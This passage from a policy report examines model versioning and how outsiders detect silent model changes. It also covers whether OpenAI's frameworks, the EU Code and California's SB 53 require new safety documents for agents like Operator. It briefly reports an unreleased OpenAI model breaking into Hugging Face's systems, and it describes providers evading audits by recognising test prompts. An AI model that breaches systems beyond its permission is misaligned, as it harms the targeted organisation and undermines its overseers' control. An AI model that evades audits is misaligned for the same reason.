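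Other companies also redirect model names. According to Google's cloud documentation, an auto-updated Gemini alias always points to the latest stable model. Groq, a hosting service, automatically moves requests for some older Llama models to newer variants. Groq's redirect is more likely to mislead someone than an alias with "latest" in its name, because an old model's name seems to refer to a specific model.

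Some APIs accept a seed, a number that controls the randomness in a model's answers, and most let users turn the randomness down. Either setting can help an auditor repeat a test on one snapshot, but the company can still replace the snapshot before she repeats it.

### Content hashes

Replicate, another hosting service, uses a better method. It identifies each version by a content hash, a short code calculated from the files, so any change to the files changes the code. Older versions remain available under their own hashes, so an auditor who writes down the hash during a test can request the same version months later. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent at any of the other fifteen companies.

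The user still has to trust Replicate to run the version that the hash identifies, because she receives the model's answers and not its files. But a company would have to break its own system's rules or lie to serve a different model under the same hash, whereas it can change the model behind an alias without doing either.

Commercial secrecy is a poor reason not to publish a hash of a model's weights, since nobody can work out the weights from the hash. A better objection is that the hash covers only part of an agent. For example, it would not have changed when OpenAI revised Operator's injection monitor.

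Hosts often quantize models, which means storing the weights with less numerical precision so that they run more cheaply. This can affect how a model behaves. Together AI states the precision for each model, including OpenAI's openly released `gpt-oss-120b`. Groq serves the same model without stating its precision, and none of the other five hosts disclose it either. Abraham and Bucknall conclude that hosts omit such details by choice, not because of a technical limitation, and the evidence from Replicate and Together AI supports this.

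### One model on several services

The same model snapshot can behave differently depending on who runs it, so identifying the snapshot may not be enough to identify the system that was evaluated. Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters to OpenAI's models by default, while OpenAI's own API doesn't apply those filters. A refusal rate measured through one service may therefore be wrong for the other, even with identical weights.

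Retirement dates also differ between developers and cloud platforms. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Cohere retired one of its Command R models in September 2025, and Bedrock kept it for another eleven months. Someone who checked only the developer's page would have concluded that the model was no longer available and that any card describing it was out of date. Operator's old model similarly remained available after its website version ended.

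The scorecard's totals for hosting services don't show most of these differences. Six of the seven hosts scored three out of four and Fireworks AI scored two, so the totals would do little to help a customer choose a host. Replicate and Together AI got the same total, although each discloses something valuable that the other doesn't.

### Terms that restrict testing

When the documents don't connect a card to a running model, an outsider can test the model directly and compare the results with the card. A company's terms of service may discourage this. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine developers as restricting benchmarking, but their restrictions differ a great deal.

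Cohere has the clearest ban on benchmarking. Its terms prohibit using the service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses about competing products, which could plausibly extend to benchmarking. The scorecard treats both kinds of clause alike, so "six of nine" overstates how firm the restrictions are. Researchers have tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google many times and published unflattering results, which suggests that the clauses don't stop most academic work.

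These clauses could still have some effect. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause of this kind, and press reports at the time listed benchmarking among the concerns. OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a university. But a small testing company with paying clients might not want to risk losing access. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith testing and rules on which changes a developer must disclose.

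Cohere has the highest percentage on the disclosure scorecard, 62.9, just ahead of OpenAI's 62.2, because two questions about chatbots didn't apply to it. Yet it also has the strictest ban on checking what it discloses.

### What the scorecard leaves out

A zero on the scorecard means that Abraham and Bucknall found no public evidence. A developer may have complete internal records that link every test result to the exact model in use. Regulators with the power to request those records could trace results to the model much more easily than the public could, and the study doesn't measure that.

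Borderline scores also depend on one person's judgement. The audit should have caught unsupported scores, but there was no second independent rating to show how often another rater would have disagreed. Meta scored lowest, but part of its API was behind a waiting list, which limited what the rater could check.

The finding that outsiders can't match any developer's published evaluation to its running system rests on a demanding standard, which requires a public way to confirm that the model behind the API is the one evaluated. Anthropic's documents would nearly suffice for a customer who trusts the developer's identifiers. The other eight developers' documents fall short even for that customer, because they don't name the evaluated snapshot.

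The study's main limitation for this subject is that it covers APIs and chatbots but not agent products. Matching an agent to its card would require the versions of its prompts, tools and monitors as well as its model, so the results for agents would probably be worse.

### Versions and updates in other indexes

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored thirteen companies on 100 indicators of openness, including whether each publishes a change log and whether it discloses a protocol for versioning and retiring models. All thirteen publish a change log, but at least six (Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI) lack a versioning protocol. Wan and colleagues warn that developers building on these companies' models may struggle to understand changes or to make sure they are using the right version.

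A company earns the index's change-log point by having a log, whereas its result on the scorecard also depends on what the log contains, so change logs can look like a strength in the index and a weakness in the scorecard. Abraham and Bucknall describe the index as finding that disclosure after deployment is among the weakest areas. That is true of information about who uses the models and with what effects, but the two indicators on updates belong to a group about releases, which had one of the highest averages in the index, at 69 percent.

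The index also covers one flagship model per company, chosen as of May 2025. For OpenAI this was o3, which went into Operator that month. A good score for o3's documentation would not have shown whether Operator's card was up to date.

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) write in *AI Transparency Atlas* that developers rarely revise their documents after major capability updates and safety interventions. This may well be true, but their method can't establish it. They had three language models judge how complete the public documentation was for each of 50 models. To test the claim, they would have had to compare the documents before and after each model changed.

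Mamirov and colleagues give versions little weight in their scoring. The model's version counts for 2 points out of 100 and its progression from earlier versions for 1, so a developer could omit both and still score 97. They rate xAI at about 80 percent, among the best in their sample, although Wan and colleagues found no versioning protocol at xAI. A developer can therefore score well on transparency even if readers can't match its documents to a version.

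### How many agents have their own card

The most relevant of these surveys, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), documents 30 agent products as they stood on 31 December 2025. It uses public information, which the companies had four weeks to correct. It found agent-specific system cards for only four products: ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Most of the agents therefore had no card that could become stale. For 25 of the 30, it found no internal safety results.

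Even the count of four may be too high. In a case study in the same paper, Staufer and colleagues count only two agents with a dedicated card, ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The entry for Claude Code shows why the count is uncertain. Its safety results come from the card for Claude Opus 4.5, a general model card with a section on misuse of agents. Claude Code users can also choose a different model from the one that card covers.

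The count also doesn't separate current cards from stale ones. It includes ChatGPT agent for its July 2025 card, although the index's page on the product lists GPT-5.1 among its models. The index records the month of an agent's latest update and the agent's model, with the exact version if available. It doesn't keep a history of earlier models, so a reader can't use it to work out which model a card described.

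Most of the 30 agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, often in products made by companies other than the model's developer. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, offers Breeze agents that run only on OpenAI models and select the model automatically. To match a Breeze agent to a safety evaluation, a customer would need HubSpot to disclose which OpenAI model snapshot it was using and OpenAI to disclose which snapshot it had tested. Staufer and colleagues warn that documentation covering only the model may falsely reassure buyers and regulators.

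## How outsiders detect an unannounced model change

When a developer doesn't disclose which model a product runs on, an outsider can save the product's answers to some prompts, ask the same prompts again later and compare. The answers may differ even if the model hasn't changed, because language models usually choose each token partly at random. As Kaplan points out, Chen and colleagues measured how often the same version of a model gave different answers to a repeated question, and found rates of 2.8 and 7.0 percent. An auditor needs a way to tell this ordinary variation from a real change.

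### False alarms and power

Let P be the distribution of a service's responses on the first date, meaning the probability of every possible response to each prompt, and let Q be the distribution on the second date. The auditor can observe only a sample of responses from each. She starts by assuming that P = Q, measures how much the two samples differ, and concludes that something has changed if the difference exceeds a threshold.

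The false-alarm rate is the probability that an auditor reports a change when P and Q are the same. Power is the probability that she detects a real change. Auditors usually fix the false-alarm rate in advance, often at 5 percent, and then look for the test with the most power. Power rises with the number of samples and the size of the change, so a test that reliably detects a new model can still miss most small updates.

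A 5 percent false-alarm rate is reasonable for a single audit. Repeating the test every hour at that rate produces an average of more than one false alarm a day, so continuous monitoring needs a much stricter threshold.

### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs only the text of the responses. It works as follows:

1. The auditor chooses a set of prompts. Gao and colleagues mostly used 25 snippets of Wikipedia, each 100 characters long and in one of five languages, and asked the model to continue them.
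2. She collects about ten responses per prompt from each source, up to 50 tokens long, with the normal amount of randomness.
3. She takes pairs of responses to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token. This count is the string kernel, written k.
4. She combines the averages of these counts into a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD.
5. She compares the distance with the values that chance alone would produce.

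If y and y′ are two responses from P, and z and z′ are two responses from Q, the distance is:

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 × E[k(y, z)]

E is the average over all such pairs. Suppose two old responses match at 12 positions on average, two new responses also match at 12, and an old and a new response match at only 10. The distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 10) = 4. If nothing had changed, all three averages would be about the same and the distance would be close to zero.

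To set the threshold, the auditor can pool all the responses, split them at random into two groups and recalculate the distance, repeating this many times. These groups differ only by chance, so for a 5 percent false-alarm rate, she sets the threshold at the distance that only 5 percent of the random splits exceed.

Counting the positions where two texts match is a crude way to compare them, but it works well with small samples. A test for identical responses might find none among ten long answers.

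Gao and colleagues tried the test on five open models that they had quantized or watermarked (altered so that their text is recognisable later). Its median power was 77.4 percent with ten samples per prompt, but it did much worse when they only halved the numerical precision of the weights. They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on computer code and could detect the change more than half the time after 42 training steps, even though the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

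Replacing one model with another was easier to detect. The test detected every swap among 13 models except some within the Llama family, where its statistical power was about 75 percent. Products usually move to a newer model from the same developer, and those changes may be among the harder ones to detect.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints serving four Llama models (an endpoint is one model offered through one provider's API). They found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. One provider, Perplexity, failed every test. Its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 was.

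Meta's published weights gave auditors a fixed reference. A closed model like GPT-5.5 has no such reference, so an auditor has to compare its responses with ones she collected earlier. Someone who starts testing OpenAI's deep research now can detect its next model change but can't find out whether the model changed in June.

### Tracking a single token

Model Equality Testing requires so much text that running it every hour would be expensive. Some APIs also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely next tokens. An update too small to change the model's answer can still change these numbers.

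In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent models the single letter "x", requested one token in reply and recorded the log probability of each candidate token. These values fluctuate even when the model stays the same, partly because a server processes several users' requests together. They therefore repeated the request, averaged each token's log probability and measured how far the averages moved between two periods. They set the threshold for detecting a change using random splits of the data, much as in Model Equality Testing.

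The sensitivity test compared the methods on 290 altered versions of five small open models. Each method's score is the probability that it rates an altered model as more different from the original than an unaltered one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915 overall and Model Equality Testing scored 0.670. Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, but it was less reliable at detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that changes the weights far less.

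Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They used a strict threshold of 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's usual variation, so chance probably explains few of these. But no provider confirmed a change. Lambda and Nebius declined to share details, although Nebius said it made changes regularly, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply.

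The 19 OpenAI endpoints tracked showed no changes. This is some evidence that OpenAI keeps its API snapshots stable, but it doesn't show whether the company keeps the same model in ChatGPT or its agents.

Only 23 percent of the endpoints that researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. Providers can also make the method more expensive. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, though not through its own API.

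#### Prompts on the border

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that achieves much of the same sensitivity without log probabilities. It searches for "border inputs", prompts where a model's two most likely first tokens have almost equal probability.

Outsiders can test for an unannounced model change by setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero and sending border inputs, for which the model's top two tokens are almost equally likely. The model sometimes returns one token and sometimes the other, and even a tiny update can make one of them stop appearing. On an ordinary prompt, the model clearly prefers one token and returns it every time, so a small update makes no visible difference. Chauvin and colleagues proved that as the temperature approaches zero, the signal from a small change vanishes on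 ordinary prompts but grows without limit on border inputs.

Rounding and small variations in computation make exact ties fairly common in practice, though in theory they should almost never occur. To find them, the auditor sends random short prompts three times each and keeps those whose answers differ. She then samples each of these border inputs 50 times as a reference. Later checks need only three samples from each of five border inputs.

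Three samples from one border input would be too few. If two tokens are equally likely, all three samples will be the same a quarter of the time by chance (2 × ½ × ½ × ½ = ¼), so the method averages over several prompts. In live monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues also counted a change only if it lasted at least four days.

Researchers monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and identified eight changes. Together AI had disclosed one of them in a public changelog. In January 2026, it had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion. An auditor who gets an alarm should therefore check the release notes before calling an update unannounced.

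The method failed on two Amazon endpoints because they hid the model's reasoning, which made the first token invisible. A wider search of 131 endpoints found no border inputs for about a fifth of them. All 131 were cheap, so the search probably left out most of the expensive models that commercial agents use.

### Providers that hide a substitution

These tests become less reliable if a provider tries to evade them, for example by sending only some requests to a cheaper model, or by recognising test prompts and answering those with the advertised model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) audited several detection methods on the assumption that providers attempt such evasion.

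Asking models to identify themselves worked poorly. They usually named only their model family, and an instruction in the system prompt could often make them claim to be something else. Cai and colleagues also trained classifiers on 10,000 responses from each version of a model, but these did no better than chance at telling whether a response came from a quantized version.

Model Equality Testing also did worse than in Gao and colleagues' experiments. On smaller models, it detected quantization less than 20 percent of the time. On larger models, it did no better than chance when the provider used the quantized version for only 20 percent of responses.

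Cai and colleagues got the strongest results when they compared an API's log probabilities with those from their own copy of the model. Outsiders can't do this with closed models because they don't have a copy. Even with open models, different hardware and software produce slightly different log probabilities.

The table compares the four approaches. The yearly costs are for hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1 prices.

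| Method | Access needed | Cost | Smallest change detected | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text, plus reference weights or earlier responses | Under $1 per audit, or $146 a year | 42 steps of fine-tuning, more than half the time | Slight changes in precision; changes that affect few requests |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities for one token | $0.14 a year | One step of fine-tuning | APIs without log probabilities; LoRA |
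| Border inputs | One token of text at the lowest temperature | $2.20 a year | One step of fine-tuning, slightly less reliably | Hidden reasoning; models without border inputs |
| Comparison with a reference copy | Log probabilities and a copy of the model | No price given; the auditor must run the model | Quantization | Closed models; different hardware or software |

Cai and colleagues suggest trusted execution environments as an alternative, which are protected areas of a chip that can certify which code and weights produced an answer. In their test, using them reduced throughput by less than 3 percent when the server handled many requests at once. But the provider has to install them, so they don't help outsiders if the provider won't cooperate.

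### Why agent products are harder to test

An API user can send the letter "x" and receive one token, but ChatGPT Work adds its own instructions and may search the web before replying. The app also doesn't show token probabilities or let the user set the temperature, so neither of the cheapest detection methods works.

An auditor could test the product's documented model through the API, but that wouldn't show whether the product still uses it. She also can't see which model handled a request. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine developers they studied discloses this in API responses.

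An agent's environment also keeps changing. If a shop redesigns its checkout page between two tests, an agent might make more mistakes even though its model is the same. An auditor can reduce this problem by hosting copies of the pages. She can also run a fixed open model on the same tasks both times. If its results change too, the cause is probably the environment. But hosted copies may miss new attacks that appear on the live web, which matter most for safety.

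#### Gradual rollouts and partial faults

A developer may give a new model to a small share of users first, so two auditors can get different results on the same day. Faults can have the same effect. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that a routing bug sent 0.8 percent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers from 5 August. The share reached 16 percent in the worst hour on 31 August, after a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic.

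Even that peak was below 20 percent, the rate at which Model Equality Testing did no better than chance in Cai and colleagues' experiment. The comparison is rough, because responses to misrouted requests may have differed more from normal responses than quantized ones do, but it suggests an outsider could easily have missed the bug.

Anthropic's routing was also "sticky", so after one of a user's requests went to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too. An auditor with one account might have seen almost no bad responses or a great many, and neither result would have been representative of the service. About 30 percent of Claude Code users during the period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

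Anthropic had full access to its own systems, but its evaluations still missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. This makes faults harder to find in an agent, because the final result of a task can look fine even if several steps went wrong.

#### Product changes that look like a new model

Three changes made Claude Code worse in spring 2026, but none of them altered the model. Anthropic wrote that each change affected a different part of its traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. At first the company couldn't distinguish users' complaints from normal variation in feedback. An outsider could reasonably have concluded, wrongly, that Anthropic had swapped the model.

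A new filter could mislead an outside auditor. If a developer adds a better filter for prompt injections and leaves the model alone, fewer attacks succeed, and the auditor might attribute the improvement to a new model. If the developer swapped in a weaker model on the same day, the filter could hide the new model's greater vulnerability.

### How many runs a safety comparison needs

Most auditors of an agent product have to resort to counting how often it succeeds or fails at a task. This measures what they care about but takes many runs. A realistic change to detect would be a drop from 75 to 67 percent in an agent's true rate of resisting active data exfiltration while its name stays the same. OpenAI published these rates for o3 Operator and ChatGPT agent, respectively.

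*AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing agents, gives a standard formula for the number of runs per version:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

For a two-sided test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, z₁ is 1.96. For 80 percent power, z₂ is 0.84. The average success rate p is 0.71, and the difference d is 0.08. The calculation is then:

- (1.96 + 0.84)² = 7.84
- 2 × 0.71 × 0.29 = 0.4118
- 0.08² = 0.0064
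- n = 7.84 × 0.4118 / 0.0064 ≈ 505

The auditor needs about 500 runs of each version, or 1,000 in total. At ten minutes a run, that is almost a week of continuous testing. With 100 runs per version, she would detect the fall only about 24 percent of the time, so a "no significant difference" result would be very weak evidence against a fall.

Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a fall half as large takes about four times as many runs. Gradual rollouts make detection much harder. If only 10 percent of requests go to the weaker model, the overall rate falls from 75 to 74.2 percent, and the auditor needs more than 46,000 runs per version.

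The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. Running the same 31 attacks 16 times each gives nearly 500 results, but they mainly show how the agent handles those 31 attacks.

Small differences between agents are hard to detect even with a whole benchmark. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that an 80 percent chance of detecting a two-point difference requires about nine complete runs for each agent, and a one-point difference requires 36. A ten-point difference may show up in a single run, so outsiders can still catch a large decline with little testing.

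Few outsiders can afford to test this much for long. DailyBench, an attempt to run benchmarks on five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Tests of agents usually cost far more per task, and a developer's terms may also restrict benchmarking.

### What a detected change proves

A positive result shows that the service's responses have changed, subject to the false-alarm rate, but it doesn't identify the cause. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* shows how easy it is to conclude more than the evidence supports.

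A 2026 paper reports running the same experiment on the snapshot `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` in May and June 2026. The experiment measured how strongly the model, acting as an evaluator, influenced an agent. This measure averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June.

The difference is far too large to be chance, and the paper concludes that a silent model update is the only plausible explanation. But a change in OpenAI's servers or a fault in the software that read the model's answers could also have affected the results. Chauvin and colleagues had tracked the same snapshot from June to December 2025 without detecting a change. If someone had still been tracking it in June 2026, their data could have helped show whether the model's outputs had really shifted.

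Some tests try to narrow down the cause of a detected change. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) examines services that pass requests on to a model, and distinguishes full substitution of the model from changed settings and from splitting requests among several models. Its method relies on reference responses from the claimed model, which an outsider usually can't get for the model inside an agent product.

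A test that finds no difference doesn't prove that the model is unchanged. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used Model Equality Testing on unofficial resellers of commercial models, and cautions that passing the test doesn't certify that a reseller is honest, because the test covers only the samples it compares. This limit matters especially for safety filters, because an auditor who sends only the letter "x" or snippets of Wikipedia wouldn't notice if a developer had weakened a filter for dangerous requests.

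Detecting a change does not show that safety has fallen. Even for ordinary performance, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between the distance their test measures and the difference in accuracy on programming tasks (an R² of 0.39, meaning that one accounted for about 39 percent of the variation in the other). One of the 37 changes in the log-probability study was probably a superficial change in how the service converted tokens to text, since the probabilities had stayed the same. The border-input study, by contrast, detected a provider replacing one model with another twice its size. An auditor would need to run new safety tests to find out whether either change had made the service more dangerous.

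## When a model change obliges a developer to update its documents

An outsider who detects a model change can't make the developer explain it. That requires a rule with an update trigger, which is a condition under which a developer must retest a system or revise its documents. For Operator and deep research, the relevant triggers are in OpenAI's frameworks and in Californian and European rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework bind only the companies that wrote them, so they did not apply to either product.

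A duty to re-test is different from a duty to publish. A company that tests a new model and keeps the results private may well make a sound release decision, but its public card will still be stale.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

Both model changes took place under version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025. It deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI applies the framework to any new or updated deployment that has a plausible chance of reaching one of its capability thresholds, unless an existing report on safeguards already deals with the risks. It gives four examples:

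- every frontier model it plans to release outside the company
- an agent that substantially extends the frontier of capability
- a significant change in how it deploys an existing model, such as major new features, that makes the earlier reports no longer reasonably applicable
- a small update, or a smaller model distilled from a larger one, with an unexpectedly significant increase in capability

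The fourth example is hard to apply because a company usually has to test an update to find out whether it is unexpectedly capable. OpenAI adds in a footnote that a model it fine-tunes, distils or quantizes from one below the "High" threshold will ordinarily need no extra safety measures, unless OpenAI has reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. By default, OpenAI therefore relies on the parent model when it makes a variant.

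Test results go into an internal Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders. The group decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear, and it recommends what to do next. OpenAI's top leadership makes the final decision.

OpenAI's promise to publish is narrower than its promise to test. It will release results for "major deployments", including the scope of the tests, the findings for each kind of capability and its reasons for deploying. But it doesn't define "major", and it may summarise or redact what it releases. OpenAI could therefore re-test a product's new model, decide the change was minor and publish nothing without breaking the framework.

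As an example of its biology tests, OpenAI describes checking whether a system can order precursor materials online, and it refers readers to the Operator card for details. When it released o3 Operator five weeks after publishing that example, it published no such test of the new system. The framework probably allowed this because o3 was below "High".

The framework may also be out of date. In version 2, OpenAI expected to revise it before any of its models reached "Critical", the highest threshold. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the document. By then it had determined that its upcoming model Astra might be "Critical" in cybersecurity, and another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September with a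 "Critical" rating. No version 3 appears to have been public by late November, so version 2 is the latest text outsiders can use to check the company.

OpenAI has nevertheless changed its practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before it moves to outside customers. The company also says it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. These reviews could catch a bad model before any product uses it. But a model that customers already use in Chat has passed the last review, so moving it into a second product wouldn't obviously require another.

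### OpenAI's governance framework and the EU Code

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices meet new legal requirements. It serves as the safety framework that California requires and as the public summary of the safety framework OpenAI keeps under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. The final Code dates from July 2025, two months after Operator's model change.

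This second framework comes closest to a real update trigger. OpenAI keeps a Model Report for each covered model, describing the model's risk assessment and safeguards. If the model is subject to the EU AI Act, OpenAI will update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the model's risks "has been materially undermined". The framework gives three examples: further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, uses or integrations into OpenAI's systems that materially increase risk, and a serious incident.

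The integrations example matters most for agents, because OpenAI accepts there that connecting a model to someone's email, say, could require a revised report even if the weights stay the same. However, the report is about the model. If OpenAI revised its GPT-5.2 report because of deep research, the old deep research card would still not mention the revision.

The revision might not be public either. OpenAI publishes details of its assessments in system cards or elsewhere "when a model launches", but it makes no similar promise for later updates to a Model Report. Regulators could end up better informed than users, which would be an improvement but wouldn't help a business customer decide whether to trust the product.

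OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary in any of three cases:

- The model's capabilities haven't materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code's own criteria.

The second exemption favors a company that releases models as often as OpenAI does. ChatGPT Work alone received new models four times in autumn 2026. Some may not have been more capable than the best model already there, but OpenAI could often have had a more capable one planned for the coming month. The exemption requires only a plan, and planned releases don't always happen. For example, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

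The six-month check covers only the most capable models, but a product can stay on an older model for a long time, as the API version of Operator did. OpenAI may also run "lighter-touch" evaluations when it releases an updated model or thinks a model's risks have changed. These can lead to a new report, but OpenAI says only that it may run them "from time to time".

The European Commission has also issued guidelines that set a compute-based threshold for substantial modifications. Abraham and Bucknall point out that this threshold mainly concerns fine-tuning and leaves out many changes to a deployed system. A developer that swaps one finished model for another in a product does no new training, so measuring training compute is a poor way to detect the swap.

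### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect at the start of 2026 and applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one.

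Most developers can publish a short report, which must include the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and the developer's website and contact details. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains this information counts as the report.

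SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". Instead, it requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they determine when a model has changed enough to need a new report. Two companies could therefore make the same change and only one would have to publish a new report, which is odd for a law whose preamble calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting".

OpenAI's governance framework has no explicit test for "substantially modified". The company's Model Reports double as California's transparency reports, and the framework explains when it updates them. But the main update trigger covers only models subject to the EU AI Act, and the lighter-touch evaluations are optional. A reader therefore can't tell from the framework how much a model must change before California's duty applies.

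Even if a model clearly needed a new report, the report wouldn't contain the information that agent users most need. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A product's weakness to prompt injection will rarely fit that definition, though it matters a great deal to someone whose inbox the product can read. The report also doesn't have to name a snapshot or list the products that use the model.

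#### A rule that covers services

Another California law applies to products. According to the summary at the start of SB 53, it requires developers to post documentation about their training data before they offer Californians a generative AI system or service, or a substantial modification to one. Deep research is a service, so switching it to a different model could plausibly count as a substantial modification, even if OpenAI had released that model months earlier.

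The documentation covers only training data, so it wouldn't show whether the new model resists malicious web pages. But the law shows that legislators can attach an update duty to the service people use, whereas SB 53 attaches its duty to the model.

### Laws in force in December 2026

SB 53 and the duties that the EU Code covers were in force in December 2026. OpenAI names its Irish subsidiary as the company responsible for complying with the Code. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), so it created no duty for either of the model changes here.

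Illinois has also passed a law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with California's and New York's laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires state officials to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update definitions such as "frontier model". This review could change which companies and models the law covers. It is less likely to settle what counts as substantially modifying a model, because the law has no definition of that phrase to update.

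### Applying the triggers to Operator and deep research

The table applies each rule to Operator's move from its GPT-4o-based model to o3 on 23 May 2025 and to deep research's move to GPT-5.2 on 10 February 2026. "Illustration" marks a rule that came after the change. For SB 53, the table assumes that both new models exceed the compute threshold.

| Rule | Operator moves to o3 | Deep research moves to GPT-5.2 |
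|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework, re-testing | Permits reliance on o3's tests unless OpenAI had reason to expect a significant rise in capability | Permits reliance on GPT-5.2's tests unless the product's features made them inapplicable |
| Preparedness Framework, publishing | Unclear, because OpenAI doesn't define a "major deployment" | Unclear for the same reason, though the model already had a card |
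| EU Code, as OpenAI applies it in its governance framework | Illustration. Unclear. If the browser materially increased risk, OpenAI would update o3's report | Illustration for the framework, though the Code already existed. Unclear, because it depends on how much risk the product added |
| Commission's compute threshold | Illustration. Probably no new document, because OpenAI described the extra training as minimal | No new document if OpenAI used the model unchanged |
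| SB 53 | Illustration. Unclear whether the variant was "substantially modified". If so, a new document is required, and an addendum could serve | Permits reliance on the model's card if OpenAI used GPT-5.2 unchanged. Unclear if it trained a new variant |
| California's training-data law | Illustration. Unclear whether the swap was a substantial modification of the service | Unclear, but if it was, new documentation on training data is required |
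| RAISE Act | Not in force | Not in force |

None of these rules clearly required a new safety document for either product. OpenAI published one for Operator anyway, and it discussed prompt injection and confirmations, which the Preparedness Framework does not cover. For deep research, OpenAI relied on the model's card.

SB 53 could treat the Operator and deep research changes differently, even though both gave users a different model. OpenAI trained a version of o3 for Operator, so that change released a new variant to the public. GPT-5.2 had been public since December, so if deep research used it unchanged, OpenAI didn't deploy a new or modified model in the law's sense.

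OpenAI's governance framework was two weeks old when the company removed GPT-5.2 from ChatGPT in June 2026. If deep research then moved to GPT-5.5, the framework required OpenAI to update its GPT-5.5 report only if the company had reasonable grounds to believe that the new use had materially undermined its case for accepting the model's risks. No known public notice links any update of that report to deep research.

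### Model or product

The strongest reason to attach duties to models is that dangerous capabilities mostly come from the model. OpenAI tests for these capabilities using its most capable settings, the best scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses. If a model can't help a novice make a biological weapon under those conditions, it probably can't do so inside deep research either. One good set of tests can therefore cover several products built on the same model.

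It works much less well for resistance to prompt injection and other behaviour that depends on the whole product. Abraham and Bucknall note that current obligations nevertheless apply mainly to the model.

Extending the rules to products wouldn't be enough, because only very large harms trigger them. If SB 53 required a report whenever an agent product changed its model, OpenAI could comply with a summary showing that the new model posed no greater risk of mass casualties, and leave out how often the agent obeyed instructions hidden in a web page. A duty to report prompt injection rates for models would also be incomplete, because it wouldn't cover what happens when a product adds access to someone's calendar.

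### Who judges the change, and against what

OpenAI makes the first judgement about whether any of its triggers has been met. Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group settles doubtful cases. Under the governance framework, the company decides whether it has reasonable grounds to think a risk has changed. Under SB 53, a developer writes its own test and then applies it.

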